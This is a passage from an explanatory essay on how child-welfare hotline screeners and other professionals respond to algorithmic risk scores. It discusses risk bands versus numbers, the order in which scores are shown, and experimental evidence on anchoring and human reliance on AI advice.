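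Categories also avoid false precision. Developers of the Static-99R divide its scores, which run from −3 to 12, into five levels, and *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* defines the top level as every score of 6 or more. Only about 4 percent of offenders score above 6, and combining rare scores makes sense when there are too few people to tell them apart reliably. A red band from 16 to 20 is harder to defend this way, because it covers a quarter of the children used to build the scale, and their risks differ widely.

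A range of probabilities also avoids false precision, and it keeps more information than a colour does. The court professionals in the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues made the same decisions with a range as with a single value. This could be evidence that a range does no harm, or the professionals may just have paid little attention to either format.

Consistency is a stronger argument for bands. If one screener worries at a score of 12 and another only at 18, similar families will get different decisions. Participants in Slovic and Monahan's study differed in much the same way, drawing the line for "dangerous" anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. A band with an agreed meaning could reduce these differences, which showing everyone the exact number does not do.

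*The case against categorical risk estimates* argues that a risk category hides a value judgment. Calling someone high risk means deciding that the risk is large enough to worry about, which depends on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous person or to detain a harmless one. In court, that decision belongs to the judge or jury rather than the expert. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* adds that a court needs to know the probabilities before it can decide how much risk justifies detaining someone. It mentions an instrument that sorts people into six groups, with reoffending rates from around 5 to around 30 percent, so most people even in the riskiest group don't reoffend.

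This objection has less force on a hotline, because a child welfare agency is responsible for deciding when a family needs an investigation. It can legitimately set a cut-off if it does so openly. The problem is that screeners may mistake the agency's decision for a fact about the family. A screener who sees red may think the tool has detected something alarming, when the agency has only decided that it has enough investigators to visit everyone scoring above 15. If it hired more investigators and lowered the cut-off to 13, more families would be shown in red even though their risk had not changed.

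Numbers make it easier to see how close a family is to a boundary, and they stay the same when the agency moves the boundary. But a percentage depends on which group researchers choose to calculate it from. The 31.2 percent rearrest rate for a score of 6 in Varela's experiment came from offenders whom researchers had identified as high-risk. Among ordinary offenders with the same score, the rate was 14.7 percent. A screener who reads an exact percentage would need to know which children it describes, but she is less likely to ask that about a number than about a word that sounds vague.

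The experiments' results differ most on whether people use the extra information in a number. Mock jurors in two studies largely ignored differences between numerical risks, while participants in the 2023 study distinguished high from low risk in every format. Screeners see scores every day, so they may learn what kind of case usually gets a 16, which a juror who sees only one number can't do. But practice won't necessarily teach them what the score means for the child if nobody tells them what happened to the families afterwards, as was the case in Allegheny before the tool was introduced.

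## Judging the case before seeing the score

The timing of a score is part of its format. A screener who sees a red 17 before opening the family's records will read them with that score in mind, while one who sees it after deciding to close the referral can compare it with her own view. An agency can change this order without altering the model or the screen. Researchers have compared the two orders in several experiments, though none took place on a hotline.

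### The order in Allegheny

As Cheng and Chouldechova describe the process, Allegheny's screeners see the risk score only after they submit the details of a referral. By then they have entered their risk and safety ratings, but they don't recommend whether to investigate until they have seen the score.

One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed a recommendation. But the researchers watched the same screener switch from screening a referral out to screening it in after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the level that triggered the mandatory rule. If only the final recommendation had been recorded, the screener would have appeared to agree with the tool. One case can't show how often scores change recommendations, but it suggests that asking staff is a poor way to find out.

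The order is also less strict than the procedure implies, because screeners can rerun the tool with different entries. Some think about the score while entering the details, and the score they expect can influence what they enter. One participant, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, didn't want "to go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise it unfairly.

Supervisors receive the screener's report, her recommendation and the score together. Even if every screener judged the case before seeing the score, supervisors would still have the score from the start.

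### The guessing game

Screeners in Allegheny County sometimes guess the score before opening it. One told Kawakami and colleagues that they would "gamble on what this score's gonna be". Another described researching the family, starting the report, noticing how much history there was and then guessing the score. The guesses were often accurate. Teams in Douglas County also guessed scores, and Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues found that the teams consistently expected a long history to produce a high score.

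Guessing the score before seeing it may protect a screener's judgment, because she has to read the file to guess well. It also gives her a number to check the score against. During Allegheny's software fault, a screener who expected an 18 and saw a 7 would have had a reason to look again. A screener who knows what the tool counts can also discount it, as some of Allegheny's staff did with retaliation reports.

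A screener who guesses the score before seeing it is predicting what the tool will show rather than judging whether the family needs a visit. Her guesses improve as she attends to what the tool counts, such as earlier referrals. The caller's tone and the details of the allegation won't help her guess, so she may come to give them less weight in her own decisions too.

She may also learn the wrong lessons. Many of Allegheny's staff believed that more people on a referral meant a higher score. More parents or alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but more children lowered it. A screener with this belief could dismiss a high score for a family with five children because she thought the family's size had raised it, when the number of children had lowered it.

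Kawakami and colleagues did not measure whether screeners who guessed the score followed it more or less than others. Staff thought they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. They attributed this to getting used to the tool and to giving up on the county's replies to their feedback. They did not mention guessing as a cause.

### Six ways to present a prediction

The closest experimental evidence on what repeated predicting does to people comes from Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They paid internet workers to predict risk in two settings. In one, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. In the other, 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. Each person read 40 short profiles and answered in steps of 10 percent.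 Green and Chen scored every prediction with this formula:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who predicted a 30 percent risk for a defendant who caused no trouble would score 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. In the pretrial setting, people without the tool averaged 0.750 and the tool averaged 0.803. People who predicted first and then saw the tool's prediction averaged 0.782, which closed 60 percent of the gap (0.032 of 0.053). The six conditions compare as follows:

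| What participants saw | Gap closed, pretrial | Gap closed, loans | Reliance when the tool's prediction was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0% | 0% | Not applicable |
| Profile and the tool's prediction as a number | 46% | 68% | Lower in pretrial, no clear change in loans |
| The same, with the tool's prediction already filled in as the answer | Not clearly different from the number alone | Not clearly different | No clear change |
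| Profile, own prediction, then the tool's number and a second prediction | 60% | 82% | No clear change |
| The number with the features that raised or lowered it | Not clearly different | Not clearly different | Lower in pretrial, higher in loans |
| The number, then the true outcome after each answer | 1% | 33% | Lower in pretrial, no clear change in loans |

Predicting first did best in both settings, but only slightly. In the pretrial setting, the average score was 0.782, compared with 0.774 for seeing the number alone (p = 0.041). Learning the true outcome produced poor results, which is surprising because Allegheny's screeners lacked this kind of feedback. After learning the first outcome, many participants apparently began treating their predictions as a yes or a no, and moved them towards 0 and 100 percent.

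Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the tool's had most of the benefit in that first prediction. In the pretrial setting, their first predictions averaged 0.772, which accounts for about two thirds of their improvement over people who never saw the tool. In the loans setting, the share was three quarters. They seem to have learned from the tool's predictions on earlier cases.

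So repeated predicting probably trains people to predict more like the tool. That helped in this experiment because the pretrial profiles gave participants only race and gender beyond what the tool used. A screener has also heard the caller. If she learns to make predictions closer to the tool's, her judgment may become more accurate on average but add less information beyond the score.

Predicting first also didn't make people more independent of the tool. Participants were more accurate in the conditions where they more often copied the tool's number exactly. They didn't reliably learn to rely on good predictions more than bad ones in any condition, and those who predicted first tended to rate the tool as less accurate when it had been more accurate. Predicting first did reduce one racial bias. Participants' departures from the tool were 2.3 percentage points less favourable to Black defendants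 than to white ones when they saw the number alone, but the gap was 0.6 points when they predicted first.

### Radiologists who answered first

Professionals working in their own field responded differently. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw an AI system's answers immediately. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

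| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Findings reported when the AI had flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

*For the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

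Answering first made the radiologists a little less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy was 90 percent for those who answered first and 91 percent for the others. With so few participants, chance could explain most of the differences in accuracy. In an earlier experiment with lay people, Fogliato and two other colleagues found no difference between the two orders.

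The study also provides some evidence about the effect of labels. The AI gave a confidence for every finding and added a red triangle if the confidence was 60 percent or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 48 percent of the findings just above that threshold and 20 percent of those just below it, a difference of 28 points. Among radiologists who gave their own answers before seeing it, the difference was 15 points (40 percent compared with 25 percent).

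The triangle can't have caused much of that smaller jump, because this group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output. Most of the jump must come from differences between the X-rays. The triangle's effect on the other group was therefore probably closer to 13 points than 28, which is still large for a mark that gave no information beyond the displayed confidence. If a red band or a "high risk" label affects hotline screeners in the same way, asking them for a judgment first could remove much of its influence.

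The order mattered mainly for less serious findings. When the AI flagged something critical to the animal's health, the two groups reported it at nearly the same rate, 67 and 65 percent. Hotline staff may likewise resist a score more when they see an immediate danger to a child, and be easier to sway on ambiguous referrals.

### Making people stop and think

Asking for a first answer is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation.

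Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways of holding back an AI's advice. They showed 199 internet workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants had to choose before seeing the advice, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or received no advice.

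People who were shown wrong advice immediately picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time. With one of the three forcing steps, the figure was 27 percent, still well below the 49 percent for people given no advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three steps, so their results don't show that deciding first is better than simply waiting for the advice. Allegheny's original tool, which screeners complained was slow, may have accidentally imposed a similar wait.

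Waiting should help if anchoring happens because people adjust too little. The study by Rastogi and colleagues described earlier, which first appeared as *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), drew on the idea that people stop adjusting early as a sensible trade between time and accuracy, so more time should lead to more adjustment. Extra time helped its participants slightly.

Newer evidence from experts is consistent with this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' initial assessments with their AI-assisted ones and found an average weight of advice of 0.51, meaning the experts moved about halfway to the AI's answer. The AI had more influence under time pressure, but Röseler and colleagues found no such effect of time limits in their four anchoring studies. A pause is therefore an easy precaution, but it hasn't been proven to help.

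Kawakami and colleagues report that Allegheny already requires workers who override the high-risk protocol to write down their reasons, which the designers hoped would make them think. Workers found the step tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. The rule also gives them an incentive to agree with the tool, since only disagreement requires an explanation. Asking every worker to write a sentence of reasoning before the score appears would remove that incentive.

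### What deciding first costs

Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step to slow the radiologists down, but both groups averaged just over three minutes per image. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a modest delay. If a first judgment added one minute to each of Allegheny's roughly 15,000 referrals a year, it would take 250 hours of staff time, or about six weeks' work for one person. The added minute would be only 3 or 4 percent of the time a screener spends on a call.

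Attachment to a first impression may be the more serious drawback. In the radiology study, people who answered before seeing the AI's results kept 95 percent of the answers that conflicted with them. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For critical findings that they had reported and the AI had not flagged, they would have sought a second opinion 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for those who saw the AI's results from the start. This is worrying for a hotline, where a screener's disagreement with the score ought to prompt a second look.

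People seem more likely to keep their first answer when they feel confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each step up a five-point confidence scale went with 42 percent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjusting for whether each answer was right. Green and Chen's participants were no more accurate when they felt more confident, so confidence may not be a good reason to keep a first answer.

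Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the forcing steps raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong. The advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so this gain alone should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, from 56 to 57 percent, so the steps probably lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the questions where the advice was right. The calculation is rough, but it means that the best order depends on how often the tool makes errors that staff can detect.

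Judging first would also have a drawback for agencies that adopt a score to make decisions more consistent. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with one another slightly less than those who saw it immediately. Staff may also dislike the extra step. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants were worse at resisting wrong advice when they trusted and liked the system more, so the design that staff prefer in a trial may protect them least.

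### One referral in two orders

Suppose a teacher reports that nine-year-old Ben Irwin comes to school hungry and falls asleep in class. The county's records show three earlier referrals, none in the past two years, and drug treatment for his mother that ended last spring. The teacher mentions that Ben's grandmother has just moved in. The family's score is 17.

In the first order, the screener sees the risk score of 17 before she opens the records. She turns first to the record of drug treatment and puts it at the top of her report, mentioning the grandmother in a single line at the end. She recommends an investigation. If a researcher asks why, she cites the hunger and the drug history, and she may be right.

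In the second order, she reads everything before seeing the score. She notices the two quiet years and the grandmother, enters "screen out", and rates her confidence 3 out of 7. When she then sees the score of 17, she goes back to the records, finds that the mother left treatment early, and changes her recommendation to "screen in". She might equally have kept her first answer and dismissed the 17 as a reflection of old history, as Douglas County's teams often did.

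The family gets an investigation either way. Only the second order leaves evidence that the screener changed her mind after seeing the score.

Recording the screener's judgment before she sees the score would take very little extra work. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a suitable form, in which people give a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale, see the AI's advice, and then give both again. The hotline's software would have to lock the screener's first answer before she ran the tool, so she couldn't change it later.

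### What the agency could count

Suppose the agency collects first judgments on 1,000 referrals with scores from 15 to 17 and no mandatory label. These numbers are invented:

| First judgment | Finally screened out | Finally screened in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen out | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Screen in | 10 | 390 | 400 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Without the first judgments, the agency would have only the bottom row, which shows that staff screened in 48 percent of these referrals. It would not know that staff would have screened in most of those without the score. The full table shows that at most 90 families were investigated because of the score, and that staff kept to a decision to close the referral 510 times despite a fairly high score. A similar table for low scores would show whether a score of 3 reassures staff as readily as a 17 alarms them.

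The agency could then check whether the changes were good. If investigators found serious problems in a third of the 90 families, and in about the same share of the 390, the score would have helped staff find families who needed a visit. If they found problems in only five of the 90, staff were probably deferring to the score. Nobody visits the families whose referrals staff close, so the agency would need later reports or hospital records to check those decisions.

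*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A hotline can't apply these definitions directly, because a risk score of 17 isn't a recommendation. The score could be correct even if the family never needs an investigation. The definitions fit better when the screen shows a default decision, or when the agency later discovers that a score was wrong, as Allegheny did.

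Some of the 90 changes would have happened without the score, because people change their minds when they look at a case twice. To estimate how many, the agency could hide the score on a random share of referrals, as the Colorado trial did, and still ask those screeners to confirm or change their first judgment. If screeners who saw no score switched to screening in on 20 of every 600 referrals, the score would account for about 70 of the 90 changes.

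Comparing a screener's judgments before and after she sees a score would measure only the effect of that score. A screener who has seen thousands of scores uses what she learned from them in her first judgment, as Green and Chen's participants did after only a few cases. Comparing new staff's first judgments before and after their first months with the tool would give some idea of this longer-term effect, although some of the change could come from learning the rest of the job.

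The agency would also have to be careful how it used the records. Allegheny's workers told Kawakami and colleagues about monthly meetings where analysts discussed how often staff overrode the mandatory rule. These meetings were one source of the pressure to follow the tool. If managers used first judgments to identify screeners who disagreed with the score too often, screeners could protect themselves by guessing the score and entering a decision to match.
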